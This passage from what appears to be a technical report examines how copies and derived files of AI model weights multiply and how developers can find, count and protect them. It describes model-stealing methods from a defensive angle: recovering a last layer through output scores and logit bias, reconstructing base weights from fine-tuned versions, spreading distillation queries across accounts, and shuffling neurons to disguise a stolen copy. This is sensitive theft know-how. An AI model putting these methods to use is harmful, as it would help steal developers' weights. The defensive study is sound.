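Dynamo can also keep a second serving program ready on the same accelerators, to take over if the first one crashes. Both programs read the same weights, so this standby adds no copy of the model. In Nvidia's tests, the standby used 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory per accelerator, compared with about 130 for the weights of the largest model.

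Saereesitthipitak and colleagues tested these methods by killing the serving program on one server with eight accelerators. The table gives recovery times with vLLM for the smallest and largest of their four models. They timed the standby from the crash and the other methods from the start of the new program, which slightly understates the standby's lead.

| Recovery method | Source of the weights | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
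|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restart | File cache in host memory | 106.4 s | 156.5 s |
| Memory service only | HBM | 80.0 s | 91.9 s |
| Snapshot only | The snapshot | 40.5 s | 189.7 s |
| Snapshot and empty memory service | Storage | 21.9 s | 50.0 s |
| Snapshot and loaded memory service | HBM | 16.6 s | 25.7 s |
| Standby and memory service | HBM | 4.6 s | 5.4 s |

In Nvidia's tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, restoring a snapshot that contained the weights took longer than an ordinary restart, while a snapshot without them cut the time by more than two thirds, even when the weights had to be loaded from storage. Operators who want speed therefore have a reason to leave the weights out, which is also safer. A thief who took only that snapshot would get details of the software and architecture but could not run the model. The operator still needs ordinary weight files somewhere in case hardware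 fails, and Nvidia stored these on the same network file system as the snapshots in its tests.

However, the memory service makes the copy in HBM more persistent because, as with Leto's state manager, the weights stay on the accelerators until an operator shuts the service down. It also adds another way to reach the weights, because serving programs connect to it through a local channel on the server. Read-only access stops these programs from changing the weights but not from copying them, so the operator has to control which programs can connect.

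Standbys would save only a modest amount of computing time. Over 18 weeks, Nvidia recorded 5,762 restarts on a cluster with 918 GPUs and about 150 replicas, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. At least 77% of these crashes left the accelerators and their memory usable. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues estimate that standbys would have recovered 79% of the GPU time lost to restarts, but the total loss was about 0.1% of the cluster's capacity. A stronger reason for fast recovery is that operators could keep fewer spare replicas. In a test with two busy replicas, an ordinary restart of one overloaded the other, and the median wait for the first token of an answer rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20. Keeping fewer spare replicas would also mean fewer copies of the weights, which would partly offset the longer life of each copy in HBM.

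### A hypothetical count for 500 replicas

Suppose a developer serves a one-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, so each copy takes up 1 TB. The developer runs 500 replicas, each on its own server. If every server has the weights on its disk, in its file cache and in HBM, the fleet holds 1,500 copies, about twenty times as many as in the training example. All the quantities are assumptions, and the total depends heavily on the delivery method.

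| Setup | Disk | Host memory | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file per server, also in the file cache | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| The same, plus a peer-to-peer cache on each disk | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| A smaller model, with four replicas per server | 125 | 125 | 500 | 750 |
| Streaming from the object store, with no local file | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The 1,500 figure is an upper limit for the first setup because the operating system may have dropped some or all of the weights from host memory to make room for other data. The count for the streaming setup leaves out weights that pass briefly through host memory while a replica starts.

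Copies disappear more slowly than replicas do. If demand falls overnight and the developer shuts down 300 of the 500 replicas in the first setup, it removes 300 copies from HBM. The disks still hold 500 copies, and host memory may hold another 500, so up to 1,200 copies remain while only 200 replicas are running. After a new release, each disk also holds the old version until the clean-up rules delete it, which adds 500 copies of a model that nobody uses any more.

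Registries, object stores and backups add to these totals. A central registry with four regional ones adds only five copies of each version, but those five survive a power cut, are stored with every other version the developer has kept, and must be reachable from all 500 servers.

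## Which derived files and outputs carry a model's value?

A compressed version of a model gives a thief nearly everything the original would, in a file one-quarter to one-half the size. Other derived files are worth less, or are useful only to someone who already has another file. By-products, such as the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, are worth the least. They let an outsider work out a few facts about the model and sometimes a small part of its weights.

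### Quantized versions

Quantization stores each weight as a small whole number. In a common method, the software divides the weights into groups, often of 128, and spaces each group's permitted values evenly from minus to plus the size of its largest weight. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.07. With 4 bits, the whole numbers from −7 to 7 are available, so the permitted values are 0.01 apart. A weight of 0.0234 is stored as 2, and the model calculates with 0.02. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, and the same weight becomes 0.0231. With 2 bits, only −1, 0 and 1 are available, and the weight becomes zero.

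Nobody can undo the rounding from the compressed file alone, but a model tolerates small errors well. Each number it calculates is a sum of thousands of products, whose errors partly cancel out. Better methods than plain rounding use sample text to find the weights that matter most and preserve those more accurately.

Models stored at 8 bits usually lose too little accuracy to matter. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises a study by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran over 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format caused no measurable loss and another reduced accuracy by 1% to 3%, while 4-bit weights often did as well as 8-bit ones. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that several 8-bit methods mostly kept accuracy within 2.5% of the 32-bit originals.

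The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how much of a model's ability a file contains. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 95.3% at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. Since the 4-bit version did better than the 8-bit one, the particular 8-bit method probably caused the drop.

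*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on very large models. It compares compressed versions of two 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models with 8-bit baselines. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The "mixed" versions keep the most sensitive parts of the model at more bits.

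| Version | File size | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit baseline | 670 GB | 83.5 | 70.1 |
| 4-bit | 377 GB | 82.7 | 70.6 |
| 3-bit, standard | 298 GB | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| 3-bit, mixed | 281 GB | 83.0 | 70.5 |
| 2-bit, standard | 228 GB | not tested | 61.5 |
| 2-bit, mixed | 212 GB | 82.6 | not tested |

Differences of a point or less are probably noise, because the same version's score on one mathematics competition varied by several points between attempts. The 4-bit files were therefore about as good as the baseline. At 2 bits, V3's score on that competition fell from 38.3 to 15.4 with the standard method, while R1 lost less than a point on average with the mixed method. These are different models, so this isn't a clean comparison of methods, but a developer can't assume that a 2-bit file is too damaged to be worth stealing.

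Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, are more sensitive to compression because an early error can spoil everything after it. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene et al., 2026) tested several compression methods on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The largest model averaged 74.8 on six reasoning tests at 16 bits, between 74.1 and 77.3 at 4 bits, and between 64.4 and 74.7 at 3 bits. The smallest fell from 72.5 at 16 bits to as low as 45.7 at 3 bits. Each test had only 30 to 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the results still suggest that large models, the ones most worth stealing, survive compression best.

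Lian and colleagues also found that compressed models often reason for longer. Longer reasoning raises a thief's computing bill. With two of the methods, the smallest model wrote almost four times as many reasoning tokens at 3 bits as at 16. At 4 bits, the largest model wrote 4% to 14% more with the three better methods. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found no such increase in an earlier group of models, most of them distilled, so the effect may depend on the model.

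Reducing a model to 2 bits per weight can greatly impair its performance. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 500 mathematics problems, a 2-bit Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved 17.2% and one with 32 billion solved 65.0%. The models often found the right answer and then repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Software that detected these loops, and either accepted the earlier answer or switched to the 16-bit model, raised the smaller model's score to 74.2%. A thief with only the 2-bit file couldn't switch to the 16-bit model but could still recover some of the lost performance by cutting the loops short.

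For some models, the 4-bit file is the finished product. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes quantization-aware training, in which the developer simulates rounding the weights during training so that the model learns to work with it. Moonshot applied this to the model's experts, which hold most of the weights, and reports all its benchmark results at 4 bits. A thief who took that file would have the same model that Moonshot's customers use.

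Compression also shortens a theft over a network, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue.

### Pruned versions

Pruning deletes weights. It suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many parallel subnetworks (experts) and a small router sends each token through a few of them. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) removed half of the 256 experts in each layer of a Qwen model, keeping those that contributed most on a sample of mostly programming text. This cut the model from 36 to 19 billion parameters.

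The pruned model solved 89.6% of one set of programming problems and 72.8% of another, compared with 89.0% and 77.2% for the original. It became much worse at predicting ordinary conversation. With only a quarter of the experts left, the two programming scores fell to 78.7% and 65.9%. The rule for selecting experts that worked best on the Qwen model did far worse than another rule on a Google model, so whoever prunes a model has to test the result.

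Other methods remove smaller parts of a model. *TENP* (He, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) removed individual neurons from the less important experts of a DeepSeek model, which lost one point of accuracy at 40% sparsity in the experts.

A pruned model can do badly on general tests and still have the ability an attacker wants. If a developer is worried about help with cyberattacks, a pruned version that still programs well needs the same protection as the full model, even if it has become much worse at other tasks.

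Jha also compared pruning with quantization at equal file sizes. Quantizing the full model was never worse than pruning when the size limit allowed at least 3 bits per weight. Pruning did better only under tighter limits, and even then the penalty for 2-bit quantization disappeared when the models could run their code and correct it once. These results come from one researcher and two fairly small models, but they suggest that quantized versions deserve more attention from defenders than pruned ones.

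### Adapters

Training a whole model for a new task means changing and storing every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the best-known way to make an adapter, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each chosen matrix:

W′ = W + BA

W is a matrix in the base model, and W′ is the matrix that the adapted model uses. B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as W, but it can change the matrix's output in only a relatively small number of independent directions, and that number is the rank.

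If W is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and the rank is 16, B and A each have 8,192 × 16 numbers, or 262,144 in total. W has 67.1 million, so the adapter is about 0.4% of its size. If that ratio held across the whole model, an adapter for a 2 TB model would take up about 8 GB.

An adapter runs only with its base model, so its value depends on who can get that base. If the base is public, the adapter contains everything private about the product, and the company should protect it as strictly as a complete set of private weights. Because the adapter is only a few gigabytes, its transfer is much harder to notice and needs closer watching.

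An adapter for a private base still reveals some information about the base. The shapes of B and A show the dimensions of the base's matrices, and the choice of adapted matrices is a clue to the architecture. The adapter also becomes fully usable if the base leaks. Storing the adapter and base under separate access controls makes it less likely that one break-in will expose both.

### Merged models and weight differences

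Developers often merge an adapter into its base model, which makes the model simpler to run. The resulting file contains the combined weights W′ for every adapted matrix and is as large as the base. A thief who takes it has a complete working model, whether or not the base was public.

Someone who has both the merged weights W′ and the base weights W can subtract W from W′ to recover the adapter's update, BA. If the base is published, the merged file's size therefore gives little protection, because all its private content would fit into the much smaller adapter. If the developer retrained all the weights without an adapter, the difference generally has no such compact form. It may still compress well when most weights barely changed, as in the training updates Cursor sent between regions.

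The difference between two adapted versions of the same base doesn't contain the base at all:

W′₁ − W′₂ = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂

W cancels out when one version is subtracted from the other. Like Cursor's updates, the difference is useless by itself, but anyone who has one version can use it to produce the other.

"Merging" also refers to combining the weights of several separately trained models, for example by averaging them, to pool their abilities. The result is a working derivative of every model used. If a team averages a private model with two public ones and gives the result a new name, a search for the private model's name would miss it. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in safeguards without reducing its performance. A derivative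 can therefore be more dangerous than the released model if misused.

### Recovering a base model from its versions

An attacker can recover a base model's weights from several fine-tuned versions of it, even if none of them contains the base model in full. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed this for versions fine-tuned from the same base with LoRA, with the adapters already merged in. The attacker needs the complete weights of several such versions, but doesn't need the separate adapters or any training data, and doesn't have to run the models.

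The method works because a rank-16 adapter changes an 8,192-wide matrix in only 16 directions, so the adapted versions are the same in nearly all the others. The base is the only matrix that differs from every version by such a small correction, and a computer can find it given enough versions.

Horwitz and colleagues needed five fine-tuned versions to recover the original weights of an image classifier, and five for the image generator Stable Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion, they used adapters that people had posted on a public website. For the language model Mistral 7B, they used either 12 versions trained to follow instructions or 8 that had been further trained on human preferences. They recovered its weights almost exactly, in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs. They didn't test versions in which developers had retrained all the weights, which they expected to be the hardest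 case. They knew of no defence and expected later methods to need fewer versions.

An attacker with all these versions already has several working models, so recovering the base adds limited value. The base lacks the safety training that the adapters contained, but the attacker could also remove that training by retraining one of the versions. The exact base is more useful for running other stolen adapters made for it. The danger is greatest for a developer that keeps its base private and installs differently adapted versions at several customers' sites. Customers who pooled their versions, or a thief who stole several, could reconstruct the base.

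### Distillation

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. A developer with access to the teacher's internals can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's text, but can still train a student on collected questions and answers. Distillation copies the teacher's abilities but not its weights, so the student can have a different architecture.

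DeepSeek used text to distil its R1 model into smaller Qwen and Llama models, with a set of 800,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues ran one of these students, which has 32 billion parameters, on the same nine tests as R1. It averaged 77.8, compared with 83.5 for the teacher, with less than 5% of the parameters. The loss was uneven:

| Test | R1, 671 billion | Student, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
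| Mathematics problems (MATH 500) | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| Simple programming (MBPP) | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 69.6 | 61.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 91.0 | 82.2 |

The student almost matched its teacher on mathematics problems and simple programming, but fell further behind on hard problems and broad knowledge. A small model has less room for facts and can learn only what its training examples cover. At 4 bits, the student still scored 77.9 and would fit in about 20 GB, compared with 670 GB for the 8-bit teacher.

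These scores overstate what distillation alone transfers. The student began as a capable Qwen model, so its scores reflect its original training as well as what it learned from R1. DeepSeek also had unrestricted access to its own model and could choose good examples, but an outsider has to work around usage limits and bans. Brown and colleagues note that students trained through query access usually perform much worse than their teachers.

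Distillation needs little enough data to worry a provider. If an outsider needed 800,000 answers and spread the questions over 1,000 accounts and 30 days, each account would ask about 27 questions a day. Many ordinary customers ask more than that, so providers can't tell from volume alone how much their models are being distilled. Once a student model exists, the original developer has no technical means of withdrawing it, and changing the teacher's weights or encryption keys doesn't affect it.

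Developers also distil their own models, either to sell a cheaper version or, as DeepSeek did for its V4 model, to combine several specialist models. How much protection a student model needs depends on its measured abilities. If it matches its teacher in a dangerous field, it needs the same protection for that field, however small it is.

### Gradients, activations, caches and embeddings

Training and running a model produces large amounts of intermediate data. Most of it reveals little about the weights by itself, but some of it can reveal a lot when combined.

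The gradients that accelerators exchange during training show how to change each weight but don't give its value. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 result in which access to gradients was enough to reconstruct a simple two-layer network almost exactly, but adds that such methods don't scale to production language models. Gradients are more useful to someone who already has an earlier checkpoint, because they show how training then changed the weights.

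Interpretability researchers record activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes, and the risk depends on where in the model they record them. If a log contains both the input x and the output y of a single weight matrix W, each token gives a set of equations of the form y = Wx. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, then 8,192 tokens, or perhaps 6,000 words of text, would in principle determine the whole matrix, provided the inputs were varied enough. Rounding and repetitive inputs make this harder in practice. The log would also be about twice as large as the matrix, so an attacker with access to both would simply take the weights. The danger is that a team might store the log less securely than the weights because it doesn't look like a model.

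Logs taken only between whole layers are much less revealing. Each layer contains several matrices with other operations in between, so the equations no longer separate into a set for each matrix.

The key-value cache holds two lists of numbers for each token at each layer, which the model reuses as a conversation continues. Two weight matrices in each layer produce these lists, but the cache doesn't include their inputs, so it doesn't determine the matrices. Its dimensions show how many layers the model has and some of their sizes. The cache reveals more about the user's conversation than about the model, so operators should protect it mainly to keep the conversation private.

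Some companies sell embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and help with tasks such as search. The length of the list often equals the model's width, the number of values it passes from layer to layer, so a customer may learn the width by counting the numbers. "Embeddings" can also mean the table that a language model uses to turn tokens into numbers. That table is part of the weights and needs the same protection as the rest of them.

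### What output scores reveal

In its last step, a language model turns a list of h numbers, where h is its width, into one score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wg

Here g is the list of h numbers, W is the last layer's matrix, and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

In a tiny model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two, W has five rows and two columns, and every list of scores is a blend of those two columns in different proportions. Each list has five numbers, but only the two proportions can vary independently. An observer who sees two lists that aren't multiples of each other can therefore blend them to produce any third. With a width of 8,192, the first 8,192 lists will generally be independent, and every later one will be a blend of earlier ones. The number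 of independent lists is called the rank, and here it equals the width.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list of scores is an exact blend of others. But these errors are tiny compared with the real variation, so standard software can separate the two. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) found that in a toy model with a width of 64, the strength of the variation dropped by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th direction.

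An observer can also recover most of the information in W, the last layer, from the same data. The recovered matrix differs from W by an unknown mixing of its columns, which outputs alone can't fully resolve.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial models in early 2024, with OpenAI's permission. They recovered the entire last layer, up to this ambiguity, of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The widths were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed. They also found the exact widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800, but withheld those widths at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the full layers of these two models would have cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do so.

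OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but a feature called logit bias let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Customers could combine the two to reconstruct the full lists of scores. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss defences that include removing logit bias, forbidding customers to use it together with probabilities, and adding random noise to the scores. Hiding only the probabilities would not have been enough, because a slower version of the attack worked with logit bias alone.

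Noise protects the weights better than it protects the width. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered layer grew in step with the noise, but the width was still recognisable at every noise level tested.

With the numbers above, the last layer has about 819 million weights, less than 0.1% of a trillion-parameter model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layer beneath it. Khilar offers an explanation. In the toy model, very different inner layers produced identical outputs, and 87.5% of the weights in one inner matrix could change without any visible effect. If large models behave similarly, no amount of querying would determine their inner weights exactly, although nobody has proved this for realistic architectures. Distillation remains the greater threat from outputs, since it needs only the text that every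 customer receives.

### Ranking the artifacts

The table lists artifacts roughly from most to least valuable. Sizes are relative to a 16-bit original, and the last column is a judgement based on what a holder gains.

| Artifact | Relative size | What it yields | Protection it warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged or fine-tuned version | 100% | The whole model with altered behaviour, possibly without safeguards | Same as the original |
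| 8-bit version | About 50% | Practically the whole model | Same as the original |
| 4-bit version | 25–30% | Nearly the whole model | Same as the original |
| Adapter for a public base | Often under 1% | The whole product | Same as a full set of private weights |
| 2-bit or 3-bit version | 15–25% | Between nearly everything and a badly weakened model | Same as the original, unless tests show that the dangerous abilities are gone |
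| Version with half the experts removed | About 55% | Strong ability in one field, weak elsewhere | Same as the original, unless tests show that the dangerous abilities are gone |
| Distilled model | Any; under 5% of the parameters in DeepSeek's case | Much of the teacher's ability, with less knowledge | Set by its own measured abilities |
| Log of a single matrix's inputs and outputs | About twice the matrix | In principle, the matrix | Same as the weights |
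| Adapter for a private base | Often under 1% | Nothing that runs; the dimensions of the base | Confidential, with separate access from the base |
| Gradients | Up to 100% per step | The direction of training, mainly useful with an earlier checkpoint | Kept inside the training cluster |
| Full output scores | One number per vocabulary token | The width and an altered form of the last layer | No public access to full lists or to features that reveal them |
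| Key-value cache | Grows with the conversation | The conversation and some layer sizes | Same as users' data |

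## How can an organisation find, count and reduce its copies?

An organisation can protect a copy of its weights only if it knows that the copy exists. RAND listed "additional (less secure) copies" among the 38 attack methods it identified, in a group with configuration errors and neglected ways of logging in. Each of these lets an attacker bypass the main defences. Some extra copies are deliberate, such as a backup that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't secured. Others are leftovers, such as old checkpoints or a researcher's forgotten temporary copy.

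RAND's examples come from other fields. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel. Attackers accessed Uber's user data through backups in a less secure, non-production environment. Several companies discarded hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street. It held details of security patrols, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

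None of these cases involved model weights, which are much larger than most of the files that people lose. However, RAND also describes a 2023 incident in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, because an access token gave wider permissions than intended. That is as much data as 19 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, so size alone doesn't prevent accidental exposure.

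RAND's main advice is to keep every copy on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring, because many other protections depend on this. In its later study of stolen know-how, RAND judged know-how harder to protect than weights because it is spread across an organisation. A developer that lets its weights spread in the same way makes them harder to protect too.

### Why the number matters

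Suppose each copy has the same yearly chance p of theft, and the theft of one copy makes the theft of another no more or less likely. Each copy then survives the year with probability 1 − p, and all n copies survive with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

chance of losing at least one copy = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.1%, an illustrative value, not a measured rate. Three rows use the hypothetical counts from the sections on training and serving.

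| Copies | Yearly chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 77 (the training run) | 7.4% |
| 500 (serving, streamed from the object store) | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,500 (serving, with disk and host-memory copies) | 78% |

Real copies share risks. Servers in one fleet run the same software under the same administrators, so one flaw or stolen password can expose all of them. Suppose that 0.09 percentage points of each copy's 0.1% risk come from a shared failure that exposes every copy, and 0.01 points come from causes specific to that copy. The chance of losing at least one of 1,000 copies is then 9.6% instead of 63%. It is lower because the shared failure exposes all the copies at once, and a thief gains no more from 1,000 identical copies than from one. But deleting copies can't bring the chance below 0.09%, because the shared failure would expose the last copy too.

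Copies also differ in how well the organisation protects them. If 1,000 server copies each have a 0.001% chance of theft and one copy on a laptop has a 5% chance, the total chance of theft is about 6%. Deleting 900 of the server copies would reduce it to 5.1%, while deleting the laptop copy would reduce it to 1%. It is therefore more important for an organisation to know how many separately managed places hold its weights, and which is the weakest, than to know the exact number of copies.

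### What an inventory records

An inventory has an entry for each artifact, meaning each distinct set of weights or file derived from one. The table shows part of an inventory for an imaginary model, M1.

| Artifact | Owner | Location | Parent | Sensitivity | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final 16-bit weights | Release team | Object store | Last training checkpoint | Highest | Yearly review |
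| 8-bit serving version | Serving team | 500 servers | Final weights | Highest | Two days after replacement |
| 4-bit test version | Testing team | Test cluster | Final weights | Highest | 14 days |
| Customer's adapter | Product team | Second object store | Final weights | Confidential | End of contract |
| Crash dump | Hardware team | Debugging server | 8-bit serving version | Highest until examined | 7 days |

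The owner is the team that has to explain why the artifact still exists. The parent field lets the security team trace everything made from a given model. If new tests show that M1 is more dangerous than the developer thought, the security team can find its compressed versions and adapters and tighten their protection as well. When a file reaches its expiry date, the system deletes it unless its owner asks to keep it, so deletion doesn't depend on someone remembering to do it.

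One artifact can have hundreds of copies, and the location field has to cover all of them. Staff couldn't update the field by hand for a serving fleet that grows and shrinks every day, but the software that starts and stops replicas could update it automatically. That software would also have to count copies on disks and in host memory. In the earlier example of a fleet overnight, a list of running replicas would show 200 copies when up to 1,200 existed.

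Each entry can also include the file's digest and a digital signature. To sign a file, its owner combines the digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that the owner approved the contents and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the copy is in an approved place, because a stolen copy has the same signature as the original.

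### Finding copies that nobody registered

Making a copy requires reading the weights, so access logs are a good place to start. RAND's requirements for SL1 already include a record of which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, staff can add to the log but not edit it. A security team can compare these records with the inventory. If an object store logged 520 complete downloads of a model and the inventory lists 500 servers, the team has 20 downloads to explain. Some may be servers retrying after a failed attempt, and others may be unregistered copies. The team also has to add up partial reads, because an account that reads 100 GB a day can read all of a 1 TB model in ten days.

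Like a registry's log, the object store's log doesn't record copies of copies, such as transfers between servers, memory snapshots and crash dumps. Storage scans can find some of these. RAND's SL2 requires a developer either to block copies that break its rules or to search its network for them regularly. A scan can look first for known digests, then for file formats that usually contain weights, and finally for any unusually large file or folder. The last check can find compiled engines, memory snapshots and encrypted copies, since encryption doesn't hide a file's size. The scan also has to cover backups, package caches and researchers' machines, where staff are least likely to have registered a copy.

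An organisation can estimate how many copies it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose a review of the logs finds 60 copies, a disk scan finds 50, and 40 copies appear in both. The scan found 40 of the 60 copies known from the logs, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all copies, there are 75 in total. The searches found 70 between them, so about five are still missing. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low when both searches overlook the same places. For example, if neither search covers laptops, the estimate leaves out any copies there.

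### What a hash misses

Changing a single bit of a file produces an unrelated digest, which makes digests excellent for detecting tampering but poor for recognising altered copies. Quantization changes nearly every stored number, so the digest of a model's 4-bit version has nothing in common with the original's.

An ordinary file hash also misses copies that have been re-sharded, meaning that the same weights are split into different files. If a developer stores a model as 100 files and a colleague saves it again as 64, none of the 64 hashes will match, even though every weight is the same. A more careful scan can reassemble each matrix, put its numbers into a standard order and format, and hash the result. The table compares these two methods with a direct comparison of the numbers.

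| What happened to the copy | File hash | Hash of each matrix | Comparison of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone renamed or moved it | Match | Match | Match |
| Someone split it into different files | No match | Match | Match |
| One more training step changed it | No match | Mostly no match | Very close match |
| Someone quantized it to 4 bits | No match | No match | Close match |
| Someone reordered its neurons | No match | No match | Match only after restoring the order |
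| Someone encrypted it | No match | No match without the key | No match without the key |
| Someone distilled it into a new model | No match | No match | Usually no match |

### Comparing the weights themselves

A lineage test checks whether one model descends from another. A simple version takes the corresponding weight matrix from each model and calculates the correlation between their numbers. A correlation of 1 means the numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

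For two unrelated random matrices with N entries each, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√N, which is about 0.0001 for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. A quantized copy has a far higher correlation with the original. If the original weights follow a bell curve and the copier uses the simple rounding method described in the previous section, the correlation is about 0.99 at 4 bits and about 0.75 at 2 bits, where most weights become zero. A sample of 10,000 weights is enough for a scanner to distinguish such a copy from an unrelated matrix, because chance produces a correlation of only about 0.01 at that sample size.

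Further training also leaves most of the resemblance intact. A single step of reinforcement learning changes so few of a model's 16-bit values that consecutive checkpoints are almost identical. Fine-tuning preserves enough information about base models that Horwitz and colleagues could recover them from their fine-tuned versions.

A strong match shows that two models are related, but not how. Two companies that fine-tune the same public model will end up with similar weights even if neither copied the other. A developer that builds on a public base therefore has to subtract the base from both models and compare what remains. Models from two training runs that began with the same random weights may also resemble each other somewhat. Comparing weights also can't show who made a copy or whether anyone authorised it, which is one reason to keep an inventory and logs.

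A weak match proves less, because someone can disguise a copy. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so a thief can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match without changing the model's answers. The direct correlation then falls to about zero. An investigator can often undo a shuffle by pairing each neuron with its closest counterpart, but other changes are harder to reverse. Khilar's toy model suggests that a thief might even change many inner weights without affecting the outputs. Theft investigators have to deal with such disguises, but people searching for leftover copies inside a company rarely do, since someone who forgets to delete a file has no reason to hide it.

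These tests also require access to both sets of weights, which a developer won't have if a suspected copy runs on someone else's servers. The developer can prepare for this by training its model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If another company's service gives the same answer, it probably runs a copy or derivative of that model. A service that gives a different answer may still run one, because further training or a filter may have removed the unusual answer.

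### What the guidance asks for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidance on secure software development. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extended it to AI models. They recommend that developers:

- store sensitive data, such as production data, only in approved environments and approved locations within them;
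- allow only indirect access to weights, and consider preventing all human access;
- protect weights with measures such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures and approval by several people;
- track where a model, its components and its derivatives came from.

The guidance is weaker on inventories. In a note, Booth and colleagues write that models "may need to be added" to an organisation's asset inventories when it archives a release. They rate the task containing this note as low priority and the protection of weights as high. A developer that waited until release to list its models would miss the checkpoints, test snapshots and specialist models that training produces. The guidance also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it doesn't cover the copies on serving machines, which are often the most numerous. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that a model's lineage is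 hard to track, because the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning. They advise organisations to document whatever their secure development practices don't cover.

A RAND guide to securing AI systems throughout their lifecycle covers some of what is missing. It recommends keeping a central inventory of models in production, with access control, and storing weights on secure servers rather than local devices. It also recommends regular backups of the weights, partly as a defence against theft. Backups help a developer recover from damage or sabotage, but each one is another copy that a thief could take. The inventory should therefore include every backup, with the same sensitivity rating as the original.

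The most detailed recent framework is RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August. It sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, covering 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. It adapted them from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue's controls on inventory, media and removal apply readily to weights:

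| SP 800-53 control | General requirement | Use for weights |
|---|---|---|
| CM-8, component inventory | List the hardware and software in a system | Show which machines could hold a copy |
| CM-12, information location | Record where specified information is and who can access it | Show which machines do hold one |
| MP-7, media use | Restrict or ban certain storage devices | Keep weights off removable drives |
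| MP-6, media sanitization | Remove data before disposing of or reusing media | Prevent copies from leaving on old drives |
| PE-16, delivery and removal | Authorise and record equipment entering and leaving a site | Account for every drive that leaves |

CM-12 comes closest to the inventory described above. A company can have a complete list of its servers and still not know which ones hold a cached model.

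RAND's 2024 description of SL3 is more specific about copying. A developer at this level keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, which may include one each for training, research and production. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each new data centre or duplication of a production model. They approve a fixed number of copies, and the system records the copying. No third-party service has access to the weights, a condition that Cursor's arrangement with Fireworks AI would not meet.

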